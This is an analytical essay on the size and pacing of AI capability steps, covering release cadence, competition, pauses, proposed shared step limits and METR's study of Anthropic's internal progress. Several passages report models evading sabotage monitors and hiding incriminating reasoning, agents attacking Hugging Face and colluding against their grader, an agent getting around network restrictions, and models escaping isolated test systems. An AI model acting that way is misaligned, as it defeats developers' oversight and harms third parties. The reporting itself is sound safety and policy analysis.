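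Releasing a model widely but blocking its most dangerous uses, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, seems a better compromise than withholding it completely. The developer learns how the model behaves in ordinary work, and the public gets used to most of what it can do. This approach depends on classifiers that determined attackers can't get around, and if the developer later removes the restrictions, the public still faces a sudden jump in capability in the blocked fields.

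### Which increment matters for which purpose

Whether alignment lessons carry over from one model to the next depends mainly on how much more capable the next one is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI would have had this problem regardless of how many customers used the model.

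When more people use a model, its flaws can cause harm more often, but rare failures also turn up sooner. However, engineers learn little about a much more capable model by widening access to an old one.

Access matters much more for social adjustment. In November 2022, the public had to get used to the weaker of OpenAI's two notable models because hardly anyone outside the company could use the stronger one, GPT-4.

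Misuse depends on both a model's capability and who can use it. A criminal gains much from a model only if it is better than existing tools and he has access to it. A small capability step can therefore do more harm than a large one if it comes with free access or public weights.

A rule that limits only one kind of increment will miss some of the risk. A limit on capability steps would probably have done little to slow ChatGPT. A limit on the number of customers would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test.

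### New tools and more time to think

It is harder to classify a change that leaves a model's weights alone but gives it new tools or a larger inference budget, the amount of computation it can use on a task. The same tool can also help some models much more than others, so one that barely helps the current model might help the next one a lot. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in files while playing the card game *Slay the Spire*, Fable 5 improved three times as much as Opus 4.8.

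One way to classify these changes is by whether anyone could get the same results from the model before the change. If customers could already build the tool or pay for the extra computation, supplying it by default is an access increment. If nobody could, the change is a capability increment, even though the weights are the same.

The same test applies when a developer takes something away. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium on 4 March 2026 and kept it there until 7 April. The change affected only access for customers who could switch the setting back, but those who missed the notice were left with a tool that was worse at programming.

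Nobody knows the best results a model could produce. A user may find a way of prompting it that its developer never tried, and so uncover an ability that nobody had tested. For safety purposes that ability is new, even though the model already had it.

OpenAI's assessment of Astra, which covers what the model can do "with the right tools and access", suggests a practical answer. Its published hacking results also reflect Daybreak Blue access rather than the version most customers get. A developer could test each model with better tools and a larger budget than it plans to sell. Later upgrades within the tested range would count as access increments, while anything beyond it would count as a possible capability step and require a new test. For example, if testers had allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, the developer could raise customers' limit from 10 million to 50 million without repeating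 the capability tests, but raising it to a billion would require new ones.

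## What competition and cost do to the size of steps

Competition gives AI developers reasons both to save up improvements for one impressive model and to sell each improvement as soon as it is ready.

### Reasons to take a large step

A large improvement gets attention only briefly. According to Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?*, some people posted where they were when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, as people do for events like the moon landing. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the same people called that a watershed.

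AI companies also notice when a rival's model does well. In *From Code Red to Code Red*, div recounts that Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the ranking site LMArena. Google had declared its own three years earlier, when ChatGPT took off.

Even a company that wants to set an example of caution has a reason to want the best model. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that the companies they turned down then took more interest in that practice. He thinks the leading company has the most influence of this kind, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

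Each new model also has costs that hardly depend on how much better it is than the previous one. Anthropic told investors that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The developer also has to test the model, write its safety report and prepare the launch.

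Factories face a similar problem when they decide how many goods to make in one batch, and the standard formula for batch sizes can be adapted to AI models. Suppose improvements accumulate at *v* points a day, each release has a fixed cost *F*, and each point of unreleased capability loses the company *h* in sales per day. With *T* days between releases, an average of half a step is waiting for release, so the daily cost is

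*F*/*T* + *hvT*/2

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*F*/*hv*). The figures below are illustrative and assume progress of 16 points a year.

| Situation | Days between releases | Size of step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of $200 million, lost sales of $5 million per point per day | 43 | 1.9 points |
| A safety review adds $200 million to the fixed cost | 60 | 2.6 |
| No added review, but competition makes lost sales four times as high | 21 | 0.9 |

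An expensive safety review makes steps larger unless a rule also limits their size, while competition for customers makes them smaller. Regulators could weaken the review's effect by making it cheaper for small steps, much as Anthropic once used a quick test to decide whether a model needed a full assessment.

A developer may also hold back a model that improves too little. *AI breakthroughs spur race for superintelligence* (2025) cites a May 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Meta had delayed Behemoth, a Llama 4 model, from April to autumn or later because it was struggling to improve the model's capabilities. Skipping a release makes the next public step larger but leaves the internal steps unchanged.

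### Reasons to release small steps often

A developer that delays a release to make a bigger impression may lose its lead while it waits. Epoch AI finds that the lead on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with the median leader holding it for about seven weeks. PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

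Some customers switch almost as fast. Vercel runs a service that connects programmers' applications to models from many companies. In its data, a typical model's use peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026). Within a month of a model's peak, three-quarters of the teams using it had moved to another. Six in ten of the teams that switched chose a different company's model, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines*. Anthropic's share of spending on the service had halved since December, to about 32%.

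Clubic cautions that Vercel's customers are only part of the market, and that they chose a service whose main attraction is easy switching. But Anthropic's sales show a similar pattern. More than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

Customers who want a new model don't necessarily want the most capable one. The investor Tunguz (2026) found that 84% of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service similar to Vercel's, went to models that were not state of the art. The six models that received most of the traffic offered about 77% of the best performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. This demand puts pressure on developers to release new models often, but they can respond with cheaper models that add no capability.

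Investors may also prefer regular releases. OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to sell shares to the public. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook told Fast Company that each company first had to show that its spending produced repeatable progress rather than a single breakthrough. He questioned whether faster releases would bring lasting profits or only shorten each model's life.

### What release dates can show

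Sullivan (2026) found in a September article for Fast Company that Anthropic had released a flagship model every 46 days in the first half of the year and every 26 days so far in the second half. OpenAI's interval lengthened slightly, from 46 days to 51. But the time between wholly new flagships hardly changed during the year for either company.

Many of the other releases repackaged a flagship at a lower price. Anthropic said Claude Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 on most tasks and cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same evening, at half the price of their predecessors, according to CzechCrunch's *Válka o AI se už měří na minuty*. Both made advances from Astra available for everyday use.

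Suppose a company trains two base models a year, each 7 points better than the last, and follows each with six cheaper versions that are no more capable. It releases 14 models a year, or one about every 26 days. Someone who divided the year's 14-point gain by its 14 releases would conclude that the company took one-point steps, when it took two steps of 7 points.

Google released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days but did not release its flagship Pro models as quickly, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

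Industry-wide figures can also make the time between a developer's releases look shorter than it is. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted flagship releases from seven developers and found that the average gap had shrunk from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026. But the 23 releases in that half-year average only one per developer every 55 days, and because the eight-day gap is between different companies' models, it doesn't give anyone eight-day steps to study.

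Release dates also depend on marketing. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner told Sullivan that developers time releases to keep market share, win business customers or influence investors. Frequent releases are therefore weak evidence that a developer is taking small steps. The training dates of its base models and the amount of improvement between releases would be more useful evidence.

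### Step-by-step competition and leapfrogging

In 2001, Philippe Aghion, Christopher Harris, Peter Howitt and John Vickers published a version of an economic model in which competing companies improve their technology in steps. In their version, a company that has fallen behind must catch up with the leader before it can overtake, whereas in a leapfrogging model it can go straight past.

Suppose two companies sell similar products. If their technology is equally good, they keep undercutting each other and earn $1 billion a year each. If one is ahead, it earns $10 billion and the other earns nothing.

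| Situation | Gain from the next success |
|---|---|
| Level with the rival | $9 billion |
| Behind, and must catch up first | $1 billion |
| Behind, but able to leapfrog | $10 billion |

In step-by-step competition, where a company must catch up before it can take the lead, companies try hardest when they are level, because a small lead lets them escape a price war. A company that is behind has much less reason to try, since catching up only gets it into that price war. If leapfrogging is possible, the company that is behind has the most to gain.

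The leading American developers resemble the level companies. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that they are often only a few months apart. Leapfrogging better describes a developer that can buy chips, hire experienced staff and use published methods without first reproducing each of the leader's models. If it starts 5 points behind the leader and ends 2 points ahead, it takes a 7-point step beyond its own last model.

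The 2001 model treats the size of each step as fixed and lets companies choose how hard to work on the next one. It therefore explains why close competition might make steps more frequent, but not why competition would make them smaller. It also leaves out internal steps, because companies in the model have no reason to withhold a better product.

The benefit of leading may be smaller than in the example. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that many in the industry expect several developers to succeed, and that an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic was more worried about one company becoming dominant. Large customers want more than one supplier. If a developer can still earn well in second place, it can take a few weeks to be careful without losing much.

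### The cost of a pause

One way to estimate what a developer gives up by taking smaller steps is to consider how far rivals could advance in the meantime. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by a steady 14 points a year on its index since September 2024.

| Developer's decision in 2026 | Delay | Frontier progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 0.5 points |
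| Anthropic postpones pretraining | At least 6 weeks | At least 1.6 |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | About 4 months | 4.7 |

These figures probably overstate the loss, because neither company stopped all its other work. They could understate it if progress is speeding up or if customers who leave never come back.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around network restrictions during training, OpenAI began a broader pause, stopping all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and their use with software tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The company gave no end date but said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

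OpenAI does not seem to have lost ground immediately. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, when OpenAI announced both pauses. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models and to how impressive OpenAI's Astra was. But OpenAI had already trained Astra, which it released six days after restarting the large run. A training pause sets a developer back later, when its next model arrives late.

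Anthropic's delay of its next flagship should be similar. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment before it began pretraining. According to Mathur, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Those 100 or more are about 2% of the company's staff, which Mowshowitz puts at about 5,300, but they include some senior technical leaders.

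Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $7.7 billion every six weeks. Delaying a new model by six weeks would lose only part of that, because customers would keep paying for the old ones. The delay would lose about $0.8 billion in sales if the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, and $2.3 billion if it would have raised revenue by 30%. The lost profit would be smaller, since computing took 55% of revenue in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

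Unused chips could add to the cost. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in that half-year, or about $2.1 billion every six weeks. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) explains that the company has to pay for many of its contracts whether or not it uses the chips. But it can use chips reserved for pretraining to serve customers or do safety research instead, so only a small part of the $2.1 billion is likely to go to waste. Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, so it can easily afford a six-week delay if its rivals don't take too many of its customers.

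### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed the delay on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, in the filing for its stock-market listing. It warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also warned that its precautions might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster, Yeni Safak reports.

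Anthropic described this as something that could go wrong and gave no probability for it. Companies selling shares commonly list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic told investors that the delay was meant to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. A company with no interest in alignment might have done the same, so the delay can't be counted entirely as a sacrifice for safety.

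Anthropic's shareholders have less power to stop such delays than shareholders at most companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the law requires Anthropic to balance their financial interests against the public benefit, and a company owned by its founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI improving AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without this. If so, any delay in using a new model for research would weaken Anthropic's position against its rivals as well as reduce its sales.

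Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning that Amodei's essay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Tech Trenches also notes that outsiders have only Anthropic's word for both the original date and the new one.

### The lead lost with Mythos

Amodei claims that Anthropic lost more by holding back Mythos from February to June 2026. In a post on X, he wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. This is plausible, since most leads on Epoch AI's index have lasted less than four months.

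The cost is harder to see in Anthropic's sales. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, although the general public had no access to Mythos for most of it. Selected organisations could use Mythos from April. Anthropic was short of computing capacity when it released Fable 5 in June, so it might not have been able to serve many more customers earlier. Its revenue might have grown faster without the delay, but outsiders can't measure that.

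Amodei has a reason to make Anthropic's restraint look costly, because he cites it as evidence that the company puts its mission first. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. Releasing Mythos to everyone might have cost more than waiting, if attackers had used it to break into important software.

### When caution pays for itself

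A developer that moves too fast may have to stop anyway. Four of Anthropic's models got into real computer systems during security tests meant to be cut off from the internet, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks, NDTV reports. OpenAI's pauses also followed failures. A planned delay lets a company choose a convenient time and keep its staff and chips busy, while an accident can interrupt a run that has already used months of computation.

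Mistakes can also become more expensive to repair. Anthropic warned investors that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to find and correct. If engineers catch such a flaw three generations after the first model, they may have to replace every model from the first onward instead of fixing just one.

So far, however, the failures have cost the companies responsible fairly little. OpenAI launched Astra less than two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic went ahead with its listing. The financial case for caution therefore depends mostly on worse accidents that have not happened yet. Many of Anthropic's customers can cancel at any time, and five of them provide about a quarter of its revenue, so it could quickly lose a lot of business after a serious accident.

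Suppose a delay costs a company $1 billion and a serious accident would cost it $20 billion. The delay pays for itself if it reduces the probability of such an accident by more than 5 percentage points. But an accident at one company could also hurt the others. Anthropic warned that a major incident involving any developer's AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

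If the accident would cost the rest of the industry another $80 billion, the delay is worthwhile for the industry as a whole when it reduces the probability of the accident by more than 1 percentage point. A reduction of 3 points would save the industry $3 billion on average, but the company that delays would save only $0.6 billion, less than the delay costs. That company would lose money by delaying unless its rivals agreed to do the same or a law required it. Counting the harm to people outside the industry would make the delay even more valuable.

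## Whether one developer's small steps limit the industry's

A developer can limit only the steps between its own models. Rivals can advance much further in the meantime, so one company's caution does not determine how large a jump in capability the rest of the world faces.

### A developer's step and the frontier's step

The highest score of any public model on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 161.3 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of leading model in that time, an average step of 2.1 points. Counting record-setting models released on the same day as separate steps gives 22 steps averaging 1.6 points. The largest step was 6.1 points, when OpenAI released o1 in December 2024.

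Individual developers often took larger steps than the industry as a whole. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 8.5 points more than the company's previous record-setter, the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it raised the frontier by only 2.9 points, because OpenAI had made the rest of the gain in several smaller steps between the two releases.

The table compares the two kinds of step for five releases, counting models that one developer released on the same day as one release. For Gemini 3 Pro, the starting point is an improved Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google released in June 2025.

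| Release | Step from the developer's previous best | Step at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7.3 points | 2.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 2.7 | None |

When a developer sets a record, its previous model was at or below the frontier, so its own step is at least as large as the frontier's. If every developer kept its own steps to 2 points, no frontier step could exceed 2 points. A limit at one developer prevents only the large frontier steps that developer would have taken. However cautious OpenAI's rivals had been, o1 would still have raised the frontier by at least 6.1 points in December 2024.

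Many of these steps are too small to measure reliably. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new record, although the uncertainty range around a single score is often about ten points wide. It also revises old scores. In its May 2026 figures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had beaten every earlier model when it came out in February, but in its July figures it had not. Epoch's figures track models by release date, so they don't show the steps between unreleased models.

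### Which step matters

For society, how far a new model exceeds the best one already available from any company matters more than how far it exceeds its developer's previous model. A school that had adapted to GPT-5 Pro had little extra to do when Gemini 3 Pro arrived, regardless of how much it improved on Google's previous model. A criminal can also use the best model from any company.

For alignment, the developer's own step probably matters more than the industry's. Google's engineers could read what OpenAI had published about GPT-5, but they could not examine its weights or training data. They knew Gemini 2.5 Pro best, which was much weaker than the model they were about to release.

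Models from different companies can also misbehave at different rates. According to Freedom Bunker, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs in July 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. This evidence is only suggestive, because Freedom Bunker does not report how many of the runs used each model.

Some lessons carry over from one developer to another. In his September essay, Amodei urged every leading company to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had been its own, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry. An engineer at Google can learn from OpenAI's experience that agents may cooperate to attack the system that grades them. But the engineer still has to test how often Google's agents do this and whether Google's safeguards stop them.

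### What happened when leaders held back

A cautious leading developer might slow the rest of the industry, because rivals learn from its models and hurry to match them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* applies this argument to China. If American companies slowed down, the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a way to decide what to do next. It also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, agrees that a single company's pause would achieve little.

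The best test so far is the period from February to June 2026, when Anthropic held back Mythos. The highest public score on Epoch AI's index rose by 5.4 points between early February and late April, and OpenAI set the new records. Fable 5, Anthropic's first public Mythos-class model, scored 161.0 at release, slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 had also matched an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview on the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. The delay gave defenders time to repair software, but it did not stop the public frontier from rising. OpenAI might have moved faster if Mythos had been on sale, though nobody can check this.

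In August, both leading companies were holding models back. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same, and that they might have been holding back only because they were short of computing capacity or trying to control spending. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were content to let others lead, but both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

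The government imposed part of that summer's restraint. Fortune (2026) reports that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because its capabilities resembled those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic's models. OpenAI therefore slowed down because officials held it to a similar standard, not because it chose to follow a cautious rival.

According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after OpenAI had begun its September pause and while Anthropic was postponing its next pretraining run. Siegler had described Google in August as having fallen behind again. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Anthropic itself released two new models five days later. Developers had probably trained most of these models before the pauses began. The releases therefore show that companies did not hold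 back finished models because a rival had paused, but they do not show whether the pauses affected what companies were training.

### How far behind open models are

Restraint by the leading companies may also fail because other developers publish their models' weights. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

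The estimate of four months may be too short. At the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, scored 152.7, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier.

If the leaders stopped and open developers kept their pace, open models would therefore catch up within about four to seven months. But open developers might progress more slowly without new closed models to learn from.

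### Whether restraint leads to a larger jump

Research continues during a pause, as it does during a waiting period, and the developer can also buy more chips. Critics of pauses call the unused chips and methods an overhang. They worry that the developer will use them all in its next model and take a larger step than it would have without the pause.

This could happen at Anthropic. Mynavi News reports that the company is continuing small-scale research while its next large pretraining run waits until January.

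A new method can raise the frontier abruptly. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason before answering brought a one-off jump in capability, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. One of these models, OpenAI's o1, made the largest frontier step on record. If developers saved up several such methods during a pause, they could combine them in the first model afterwards.

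A long wait between records does not always end in a large step. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 beat it by 6.1 points, while o1 led for 98 days before a Google model beat it by about 2 points. Both waits occurred while companies were competing normally, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a deliberate pause.

The effect on the frontier also depends on how many developers stop releasing models. Suppose several companies have equally capable models and each improves by 14 points a year. If one stops releasing models for six months without losing any progress, its next model will be 7 points better than its last. If its rivals kept releasing models, they will also have improved by about 7 points, so the new model will barely raise the frontier. If every company stopped for those six months, the frontier would rise by 7 points at once when releases resumed.

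If a step limit still applied after the pause, developers would have to spread those 7 points over at least four models, each gaining at most 2 points. The overhang is therefore a stronger objection to a pause alone than to a pause combined with a step limit.

But a shared step limit has a similar problem, because it could leave developers with enough chips and knowledge to take a 7-point step while allowing them only 2. If the agreement collapsed, they could take the larger step almost immediately. The longer the limit held them back, the larger this jump could become, unless the agreement also restricted how fast their computing power grew.

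### Restraint that depends on others

Developers have often made their restraint depend on what others do. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does.

Anthropic's original pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate did not depend on what its rivals did. In June 2026, four months after the company dropped that pledge, its research institute said it expected Anthropic to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and outsiders could verify it. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide. The Council on Foreign Relations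 describes this as an extremely complex form of arms control.

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Pachocki and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The signatories argue that no company or country can slow progress alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

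In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz points out that the employees who signed the letter wanted governments to prepare the means to slow AI development later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. He strongly supports the request. The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies are worried, but weaker evidence that the companies would accept a limit, because it does not commit them to anything.

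Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. The illustrative table shows how much each combination of choices is worth to one company.

| | All rivals slow down | Some rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| The company carries on | 4 | 1 |

The company does better by carrying on, whether or not its rivals slow down. If every company reasons this way, each gets 1, although each could have had 3 if all had slowed down. Proof that the others have slowed down does not help, because the company then gets 4 by carrying on and only 3 by slowing down. Only a penalty or a law would change its choice.

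But suppose the company fears an accident so much that carrying on alone is worth only 2. It then prefers to slow down if everyone else does, and mainly needs assurance that they will. With these numbers, it should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that all its rivals will comply. If it has four rivals that decide independently, it needs to be about 84% confident that each one will comply. Inspections could provide that confidence.

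Anthropic's conditional offer makes sense only if its situation is more like the second case. The company has not had to prove this because its rivals have never stopped together. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months, but according to Felstead, none did.

In his September essay, Amodei explains why he thinks a slowdown makes sense now but did not in 2023. Models in 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models. He thinks another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

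He proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic therefore left limits on speed to a joint agreement. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later.

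In November, Amodei conceded that a company that is not in front can still influence its rivals' safety practices, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to race less hard. He thinks its example encourages others to copy both its safety practices and its speed, and that the practices are not good enough to make up for the speed.

### What a shared step limit would need

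Competition law is the first obstacle in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such an agreement against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause could fall into this category. A step limit would let developers sell as much as they liked but restrict how much better their next product could be, and a court might treat that much like a limit on output.

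Felstead examines a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for responding to dangerous test results. If a model fails a test, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement to prosecute. It is highest if the companies sign an agreement with each other. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The plan needs commitments, inspections and penalties to be effective, and these are also evidence of an agreement between competitors.

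A court might not accept safety as a defence either. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, so its lawyers may advise against coordinating with other developers even if it would probably win. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination they allow.

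A law imposing the limit would largely remove this problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. It would also bind developers that would never adopt the limit voluntarily. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei argues that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

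The rule would also have to deal with companies that are behind. Suppose every developer may gain at most 2 points every ten weeks. A company 8 points behind could never catch up with a leader that improves at the maximum rate, so the rule would protect the leader's position. Freedom Bunker reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already objected to the September proposals, telling AI companies to police themselves without a cartel.

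Regulators could let a company that is behind take larger steps as long as it stayed below the frontier. Society would face no new jump, but the company's own engineers would still have to deal with an unfamiliar model, so it would be reasonable to require longer testing. A company building its first model would need its step measured from something else, such as the best open model it could have studied.

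China is the hardest part of the problem because an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them, which is 7 to 14 points at the frontier's usual rate. If American companies halved their speed and Chinese companies kept improving at 14 points a year, Chinese companies would catch up in one to two years. American companies would then be only six to twelve months behind where they would otherwise have been. Unless China slows down too, American companies cannot delay their progress by more than the length of their lead without falling behind, whatever pace they choose. That delay is at best the low end of the year or two that Amodei wants.

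He hopes to extend the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres. InfoCom reports that he argues this would give American companies room to develop models more carefully. President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk of China catching up.

*America First* questions whether China would overtake the United States, since only one country can currently produce a frontier model. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, a domestic step limit would slow them too. AI Futures Project therefore suggests it may be good to start with domestic rules and then try to extend them internationally.

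## What outsiders can see of a developer's internal steps

A shared limit on steps needs someone to check that companies obey it. Anyone can estimate a public step from release dates and benchmark scores, but an internal step is much harder to see because the company decides whether outsiders learn that a model exists.

Suppose a company trains a model 8 points better than its last one and gives it to its staff. Over the next eight months it sells four versions of that model, starting with a small, cheap one, each 2 points better than the version before. Customers get four small steps, but the staff had to cope with all 8 points at once, before the first release. A company can also take small steps internally and one large step publicly, like the developer in the earlier example that built eight models and released only the last.

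Even when customers and staff have the same model, the staff may be able to do more with it. They often test "helpful-only" variants, which lack the public version's guardrails, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. They can also use far more computation on a task. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the difference in computation at something like 10,000 times.

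### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

To estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

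*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models and Anthropic did not offer them. The scores therefore came from Anthropic's own tests. To put released and unreleased models on one timeline, METR dated the unreleased ones by the day they became available to most employees. It then compared how fast scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen before and after October 2025.

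| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7x |
| METR's main analysis, including those models | 1.9x |
| METR's range under other assumptions | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR's analysis with other developers' models added | 1.4x |

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Including unreleased models changes the estimate only slightly but affects how to interpret it. The newer internal models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise kept its old pace, a reading that thezvi says the public models alone could support.

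Three of these models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so they were roughly five weeks apart. The frontier usually rises by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. If AECI used to rise at that rate, it now rises by about 27 points a year, or between 2 and 3 points every five weeks. Internal steps of that size would be fairly small, but by the end of a ten-week study of one model, two newer models would have arrived.

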